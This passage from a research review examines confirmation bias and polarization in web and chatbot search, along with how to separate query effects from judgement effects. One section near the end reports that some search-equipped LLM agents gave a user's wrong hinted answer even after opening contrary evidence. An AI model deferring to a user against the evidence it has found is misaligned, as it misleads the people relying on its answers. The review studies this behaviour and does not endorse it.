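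Kelly separates this from the question of how much effort to spend on scrutiny, which he considers a practical matter. Someone with a flight to catch may reasonably stop thinking about an argument. *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021) observes that Kelly defends selective scrutiny by comparing it with dogmatism. That is a low standard, and selective scrutiny looks worse when compared with checking both sides equally. A sceptic who found three flaws in an opposing study but never examined the one she agreed with has good reason to suspect that the unexamined study has flaws too. If she ignores this, she makes the same error as a searcher who doesn't correct for the articles they skipped.

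Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, defend polarization in another way, by showing that people can reasonably assign different likelihood ratios to the same evidence. Two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the better player, while the other thinks Jones is and concludes the opposite. Neither has reasoned badly. If people agree on how the evidence depends on the disputed claim, this can happen only when the evidence also depends on some further factor, such as who is playing white, about which they have different beliefs.

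Jern and colleagues apply this to the death penalty study. A supporter might be 80 per cent sure that the death penalty deters murder, and 80 per cent sure that most experts think it doesn't. She also believes that nine in ten studies get the right answer when the experts are right, but that bias means only half do when the experts are wrong. Two studies will then disagree half the time if the experts are wrong, and only 18 per cent of the time if they are right. So when she reads two conflicting studies, she should suspect that the experts are wrong and therefore that she is right. Her confidence that the death penalty deters murder rises to about 88 per cent. An opponent who believes that most experts disagree with him also becomes surer of his view from the same two studies.

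The original study's selection of students is a problem for this account. Rabin and Schrag mention in their summary that Lord and colleagues chose people who thought most of the relevant research supported their own side. If the supporter is instead 80 per cent confident that the experts agree with her, the same calculation takes her down from 80 to about 69 per cent, so perfect reasoners with these beliefs would have become more moderate.

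Jern and colleagues' second explanation doesn't involve experts. People may have opinions about how strong the effect is as well as whether it exists. If one study reports a very strong effect and another a very weak one, moderate effects become less likely, and each person can end up more confident in the extreme on their own side. Jern and colleagues say the original study can't rule out either explanation, but they don't claim that either is what happened.

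The researchers tested the reasoning of the second explanation on 417 people online, using a made-up medical case. Participants saw a chart of how common four diseases were, two from each of two classes, and judged which class a patient's disease belonged to. They then saw two contradictory test results. The chart and the results should have made a perfect reasoner surer of the initial judgement in one version, less sure in another, and neither in a control version.

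| | Became surer when they should have | Became surer in the control version |
|---|---|---|
| Asked which test was more likely to be right | 43% | 22% |
| Not asked | fewer than 40% | 20% |

People adjusted to the details of the evidence, but most of those who should have become surer did not. Of those who weren't asked to choose between the tests, 40 per cent became *less* sure, which was the most common response. Jern and colleagues call these results "qualified support". They show that some people polarize for good reasons when the subject is an invented disease, but not how often people do so in politics.

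Benoît and Dubra's *Apparent Bias* (2019) also questions what findings of attitude polarization show about bias. According to Fryer and colleagues' description of an earlier version, people in its model have different background knowledge that affects what the evidence means, much like the chess spectators. Fryer and colleagues reply that this kind of explanation is too flexible, because researchers who can give people any background beliefs can make any response look rational, and no experiment could count against the theory. They add that fully rational people would eventually agree if they received rich enough evidence, whereas people in Fryer and colleagues' own model can drift apart for ever. Singer and colleagues object that the background beliefs may be unreasonable, in which case reasoning correctly from them is a weak defence.

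The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks that polarization can be rational, but he argues in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that most of these accounts miss what is puzzling about it. Polarization is often predictable from people's surroundings, and he argues that the usual models can't explain that. A person who follows Bayes' rule perfectly can't expect her confidence to move in a particular direction. If Marta is 67 per cent sure now, the average of the levels of confidence she might have after a search must also be 67 per cent. If she expected to be at 86 per cent, she should already be there. The death penalty supporter in Jern and colleagues' example obeys this rule. Two conflicting studies make her surer, but two studies against deterrence would have made her less sure, and she couldn't have known beforehand which pair she would get.

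Dorst's own solution in *Rational Polarization* (2023) relies on ambiguous evidence, meaning evidence that even a rational person can't be certain how to respond to. Looking for a flaw in an argument produces this kind of evidence. If Joel finds a flaw, he knows what to conclude. If he finds none, he can't tell whether the argument is sound or he just didn't look hard enough, so he should become only a little more convinced by it. Each search can be expected to make his beliefs more accurate, but if he mainly searches opposing arguments, he will predictably become surer of his own side. This defence of his rationality works only if Joel can't tell how much an unsuccessful search should persuade him.

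## Telling the steps apart: what query records cannot show

Chatbot users asked more slanted questions than web searchers and also judged new articles more one-sidedly. The slanted questions may have caused the one-sided judgements, but a record of queries can't show whether they did, even in an experiment that assigns people to chat or web search at random.

### One random choice, several changes

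Sharma and colleagues assigned participants at random, so later differences between the groups must come from the system people used or from chance. Researchers call the part caused by the system its *total effect*, which includes everything that follows from using chat instead of web search, by whatever route.

The two systems encouraged different questions and also presented information differently. Web searchers picked articles from a list and read the originals, while chat users read a summary that GPT-4 had put together. Any of these differences could have affected how people judged the two new articles afterwards. Chat users had a higher query score and a wider gap in agreement between those articles, but this does not show that their queries caused the wider gap.

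Sharma and colleagues write in their conclusion that chat increased polarization "by inducing more confirmatory querying behaviors". This is a claim about mediation, that the system changed people's questions and those questions changed their judgements. The paper reports no test of whether the questions changed the judgements.

The total effect can also hide opposing effects. Before running the experiment, Sharma and colleagues reasoned that people using chat might put more of their opinions into their questions, but would also get a summary of several articles without choosing which to read. If both happened, the two effects could cancel out. So although the groups' attitudes changed by similar amounts (p = 0.60), this doesn't show that slanted questions are harmless.

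### What a mediation test has to assume

A mediation test splits a total effect into the part that passes through a mediator and the part that doesn't. In the simplest version, researchers multiply two numbers:

part through queries = effect of the system on the query score × effect of the query score on the outcome

The first number is about 14.1 points, the amount by which chat raised the query score. The paper doesn't report the second, so suppose that among people using the same system, each extra point on the query score went with an extra 0.03 points in the agreement gap. The part of chat's effect that came through queries would then be 14.1 × 0.03, or about 0.42 points. That would be about 40 per cent of the total difference of 1.04 points between chat and web search.

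However, people chose their own questions. Someone who feels strongly about sanctuary cities will probably ask slanted questions, and would dislike an opposing article whatever she had asked. If strong feelings explain the whole link between questions and judgements, changing the questions would not change the judgements, and the true figure is zero instead of 40 per cent. The estimate can also be too low, because a score based on three or four queries only roughly measures how someone searches, and rough measurement usually makes a real link look weaker than it is.

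Statisticians call the assumption that rules out such problems *sequential ignorability*. Its first part is that people's assignment to a system is unrelated to how they would have responded, which random assignment guarantees. The second part is that, among people with the same system and the same measured characteristics, the slant of their questions is as good as random. *Causal Mediation and Sensitivity Analysis for Mixed-Scale Data* (2021) describes this as an uncheckable assertion that researchers have measured every common cause of the mediator and the outcome. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for earlier attitude, age, education and several other things. To satisfy the second part, they would also have needed to measure, for example, how certain people were and how much they enjoy arguing.

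Since no experiment of this kind can test the assumption directly, *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) recommends a sensitivity analysis, which calculates how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to overturn the result. Small (2011) discusses another approach in *Mediation Analysis Without Sequential Ignorability*, which uses differences between kinds of people. Suppose chat made younger people's questions much more slanted but hardly affected older people's. If chat also widened the agreement gap mainly among the young, that would suggest the slanted questions were responsible. But this works only if slanted questions, and everything else about chat, affect young and old people equally, which is also hard to check.

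Search makes the problem worse because it has several mediators, each affecting the next. A person's question influences which articles appear, and those influence what she opens and reads. *The Identification and Estimation of Direct and Indirect Effects in A/B Tests* (2019) gives a version of the assumption for such chains, and that version must hold at every step, given the earlier steps. A researcher who tested reading time but ignored the questions would credit reading with effects that began with the question.

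Even assigning both the system and the questions at random would not fully solve this. To find the exact share of the effect that passes through questions, researchers would need to know how Marta would judge the articles if she used chat but asked the questions she would have asked in a search engine. Nobody can observe this, because she can't do the same search for the first time in both systems. *Extracting Mechanisms from Heterogeneous Effects* (2024) points out that, for this reason, no experimental design can satisfy the assumption. Researchers can still learn what happens when they give people particular questions, which is often more useful.

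### A mediation test with an experiment beside it

Leung and Urminsky ran a mediation test, and their study also included an experimental check. They asked 751 people what they believed about caffeine and health, and had everyone write a search term. Half then searched Google with their own term, while the other half had to search for "caffeine health benefits and risks". Afterwards everyone rated their beliefs again.

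Among people who used their own search terms, earlier beliefs strongly predicted later ones. The part of this link that ran through the slant of the search term was 0.045 on the study's scale, and the rest seems to have been 0.64. By this estimate, the search term accounted for about 7 per cent of the link.

In the group with the imposed search term, the connection was weaker by 0.14, or about a fifth. This comparison doesn't need the mediation assumption, because the researchers randomly assigned people to use the balanced term. The two estimates needn't conflict, because the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.27, and coders' ratings of a few typed words only roughly measure what a search returns.

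On either estimate, most of the connection remained after the search term was accounted for. Selective attention or biased judgement need not have caused the rest, because people who already know something about caffeine have good reason to keep some of their earlier opinion after reading a page of search results.

### How a query record can mislead

Query records can make questions look more important than they are. This can happen when strong opinions cause both the slanted questions and the later judgements, or when a search system broadens what people ask. For example, someone who types "nuclear energy is good" may get an even-handed page, in which case her query is much more one-sided than what she read.

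A query record can also make the bias in a search look too small. Marta's and Joel's queries had no slant, yet both came away with firmer opinions. The same could happen in many searches, since most of the search terms people wrote for Leung and Urminsky were neutral.

A third mistake is to blame the wrong step. Perhaps a conversational tone makes people ask more outspoken questions and trust the answers more. The slanted questions would then be a sign of the tone's influence but have little effect of their own. A designer who rewrote every question to be neutral would get a perfect query score without changing people's opinions. The opposite mistake is also possible because, as the earlier arithmetic showed, one-sided results and one-sided reading can leave a person with exactly the same final opinion.

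The ratings of the two new articles don't fill this gap, because they measure only how selective perception had changed by the end. People rated articles they hadn't found in their search, so the ratings don't show how they judged the material they did find. They also gave the ratings after reporting their final attitudes, so the ratings can't have been a step toward those attitudes. This change in perception could matter for the next search, as Sharma and colleagues suggest, if people who have become harsher on opposing articles then avoid them.

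Participants also rated the opposing article as more extreme, by 0.53 points after web search and about 1.1 points after chat. The difference between the systems was in the same direction as for agreement and trust, but not statistically significant (p = 0.21).

### Changing the results, the label or the reader

Researchers can learn more about a step by changing it and keeping the others the same. Leung and Urminsky did this for the wording of a query by showing people the same caffeine results under one of three search terms, about benefits, risks or both. The three groups' beliefs did not differ significantly (p = 0.52).

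If having the word "risks" in mind had made people notice mainly the risks, the groups should have differed. With about 84 people per term, the test could have missed a small difference, but probably not one close to the d of 1.08 that real differences in caffeine results had produced. However, the test provides little evidence about selective attention as this report defines it. The researchers assigned the terms at random, so each group contained people with varied opinions about caffeine. Even if everyone had read only what they agreed with, the group averages could have been the same.

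Two further experiments tried to change the user. In the first, 130 people searched for information on caffeine with their own terms, and half of them then did a second search. If people noticed that their first results were one-sided, the second search should have made their final beliefs depend less on their earlier ones. The correlation between earlier and final beliefs was 0.73 after two searches and 0.58 after one. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but it is no evidence that searching again helps.

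In the second experiment, 431 people received a search term about either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. Half were asked before searching how the opposite term might have changed their beliefs, and the others were asked only at the end.

| Average belief about caffeine | Searched for benefits | Searched for risks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question came after people rated their beliefs | 5.16 | 3.49 | 1.67 |
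| Question came before the search | 4.76 | 3.89 | 0.87 |

The early question cut the gap by about half. Leung and Urminsky emphasise that it didn't remove the effect, but half is a lot for a single question. Everyone had an assigned search term, so the question can't have worked by improving what they typed. It may have made them read more carefully or discount results that they knew were one-sided. Some people may also have adjusted their answers because they guessed what the researchers were interested in.

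### What broader results reveal about attention

Other experiments let people choose their search terms but changed the results. In one, 333 people typed their own terms about caffeine into a custom search engine, which showed each person results for their own term, for caffeine's benefits, for its risks, or for both benefits and risks. People who saw results about benefits had the most positive beliefs about caffeine, followed by those who saw both. People who saw results for their own terms ended up about as negative as those who saw results about risks.

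In another experiment, 770 people looked up how age affects thinking. Those who got results for their own terms rated the effect at 3.28 on average, while those who got a balanced set rated it more positively, at 3.88. When 193 people searched for caffeine, those who saw alternating narrow and broad results gave an average rating of 4.72, compared with 4.22 for those who saw only narrow results (p = 0.036). A chatbot that gave broader answers had a similar effect on beliefs about ageing. In all four experiments, people found the broader material about as useful and relevant as the narrow material.

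These results are evidence against very strong selective attention. If people had looked only at what they already agreed with, or dismissed everything else, adding material from the other side would have made no difference.

But a change in the average doesn't show who changed. People without a firm opinion could have accounted for the whole change, while those who were sure that thinking declines with age may have skipped the encouraging results. To rule this out, researchers would need to show that people changed their beliefs when the added material opposed their own earlier view. The 751-person study comes closer to showing this, because imposing a search term weakened the link between each person's earlier and later beliefs.

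The topics also gave people little reason to resist. Few people have a political stake in caffeine. The ageing experiment began with a text about whether younger or older people make better leaders. Critics were attacking President Joe Biden over his age at the time, so the researchers left him out to keep party loyalty from affecting the answers. On more divisive subjects, the best evidence that people take in information supporting the other side comes from experiments like Guess and Coppock's, whose participants had no choice about what to read or watch.

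### Interfering with clicks and judgements

Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2021) intervened at the point where people open results, in *This Item Might Reinforce Your Opinion*. Their 328 participants had strong views on drinking milk, homework, vegetarianism or school uniforms. Each saw twelve search results, six on each side of the issue. For some participants, the researchers hid four of the six results that agreed with them behind a warning about confirmation bias, which people could remove by pressing a button. Others saw the same warning over four results picked at random, and the rest saw an ordinary results page.

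On the ordinary page, 58 per cent of people's clicks went to congenial results. The figure was 54 per cent when the warnings were in random places and 34 per cent when they covered congenial results. This looks as though the warning made people more open-minded, but there is a duller explanation. Hidden results made up a third of the list and got only about a tenth of the clicks, whether or not the warning was in the right place. Suppose people gave a tenth of their clicks to the four hidden congenial results and spread the rest evenly over the eight visible ones, two of which were congenial:

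0.10 + 0.90 × 2/8 ≈ 0.33

That is almost exactly what happened. People may just have avoided the extra click.

*Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics* (Rieger, Draws and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same team with 307 people, tested the warning with and without hiding the results. Congenial results received 53 per cent of clicks on an ordinary page, 41 per cent with visible results that carried a warning, and 34 per cent when the results were also hidden. So the warning alone may have some effect. When the results were hidden, more than half of the participants never pressed the button to see one.

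The follow-up also measured attitudes before and after. The pages changed what people clicked, but Rieger and colleagues found no evidence that the pages changed how far attitudes moved (p = 0.18). A further 104 people clicked on nothing, and their views softened by 1.01 points on average, slightly more than the 0.84 points among people who clicked.

Perhaps they learned enough from the headlines and previews. But much of the softening may not be real, because the researchers had chosen people with strong opinions, who tend to give milder answers the second time and had little room to become more extreme. Only about 60 people saw each kind of page, so the researchers could also have missed a small effect on attitudes. Still, the study gives reason not to treat a change in clicks as a change in opinion.

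An intervention can also target judgement. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases arise because people fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs. In two experiments, one of them on biased assimilation of evidence about social issues, prompting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be fair and unbiased. This suggests that wanting to be fair isn't enough if someone doesn't know what to do differently. It also fits Edwards and Smith's model, in which people look for flaws mainly in arguments they oppose. If Joel asked himself whether he would accept a study's methods had it reached the opposite conclusion, he would have a reason to look for flaws in studies he agrees with too.

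### Search agents with every step on record

Researchers can log every search a language model makes, but not everything that happens in a person's head. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models that wrote their own queries, chose which documents to open, then answered a question. The experiment shows how much a record of one step can miss, though it is only an analogy for human search, since a model given a hint is very different from a person with a political opinion.

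The questions were about invented people and events, so the models couldn't already know the answers. In the part about confirmation bias, each collection had three documents supporting the right answer, three supporting a wrong one and some unrelated ones. The researchers asked each question with and without a wrong hint, in which the user named the wrong answer, said they were unsure and asked the model to check. They also tried telling the models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis.

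The table shows results for four of the models, in percentage points. "Counter-evidence" means documents that support the right answer. The first three columns compare searches with the hint to searches without it, and the last two show what changed when the hinted models got the extra instruction.

| Model | Loss of accuracy | Drop in finding counter-evidence | Drop in opening it | Instruction: change in opening it | Instruction: change in accuracy |
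|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 | +34.0 | +30.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 | +22.5 | +23.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 | +1.5 | +30.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | +7.0 | −10.5 |

After a wrong hint, GPT-5.6 Luna usually failed to find the counter-evidence. Qwen3-Next found it nearly as often as without the hint but opened it much less often. GLM-5 found and opened it about as often as without the hint, but its accuracy still fell by 21.2 points. When GLM-5 had opened counter-evidence, it gave the hinted answer 25 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent without the hint. Three Claude models showed no detectable loss of accuracy.

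GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 lost almost the same amount of accuracy, so their final answers alone would not show that they had different problems. The instruction to look for opposing evidence made GLM-5 much more accurate but made MiniMax M2.5 less accurate, even though MiniMax M2.5 opened more of the right documents.

A record of queries would have been misleading in a different way. With the hint, the share of GLM-5's searches that returned mostly documents supporting the hinted answer rose from 30 to 44 per cent. But GLM-5 came across counter-evidence as often as before, so this rise does not easily explain its mistakes. For MiniMax M2.5, the share stayed at 38 per cent, so its queries would have shown little sign of a problem.

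Even this complete log doesn't show why the models went wrong. Xiao and Yu call their categories descriptive because a model that opens a document in one search may differ in other ways from one that doesn't. GPT-5.6 Luna put the hinted name in 79 per cent of its queries, up from 14 per cent. The search tool matched keywords, so repeating the name would have brought up documents about the wrong answer even if the model had no preference for them. And a model that follows a hint may be deferring to the user rather than defending a belief.

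### A study that could separate the steps

A better study of people would randomly vary each step and measure the steps after it. It could start with Sharma and colleagues' comparison of chat with a list of results, then add the changes below. Half of the participants would get each change, and the study would include every combination of changes.

| Step | What the researchers change at random | What they measure |
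|---|---|---|
| Asking | People ask their own questions, or get the results of a stranger's questions | Slant of the questions |
| Being shown results | The system follows the question, or always gives both sides equal space | Slant of the text on the screen |
| Opening and attending | People read as they like, or see every passage in turn for a fixed time | Clicks, and gaze per word on congenial and opposing sentences |
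| Judging | People consider the opposite before rating evidence, or get no such instruction | Ratings of the evidence they actually read |
| Remembering | A few days later, people get a reminder of both sides' arguments, or of something unrelated | Recall and recognition a month later, corrected for guessing |

The first row would address the problem with the chat experiment. Suppose chat widens the gap in how people judge evidence by one point when they ask their own questions. If it still does so when both systems answer the same strangers' questions, people's own questions can't be the main reason. If the widening disappears, they probably are. Half the strangers should share the participant's view and half should oppose it, since questions from like-minded people would keep much of the original slant.

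The order of the arguments should also vary, so that people who only read the beginning don't appear to be avoiding one side. Another group should read nothing about the topic, to measure how much more extreme people become just by thinking about it.

Such a study would need about 780 people, half with a given change and half without, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2 from that change. Detecting whether two changes strengthen each other by the same amount would take about four times as many people, or 3,100. Laboratory eye-tracking would be impractical on that scale, but webcams could record gaze, although less precisely, as they did in the chatbot study by Chang and colleagues.

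The study would also have problems that more participants can't fix. Participants may care less about answers to a stranger's questions, and if they can't skip paragraphs, they aren't reading as they would at home. The study would show how much each change matters, but not exactly what share of an ordinary search's effect passes through each step.

The researchers should measure attitudes before the search, right after it and again at the memory test a month later, to catch any change caused by uneven forgetting.
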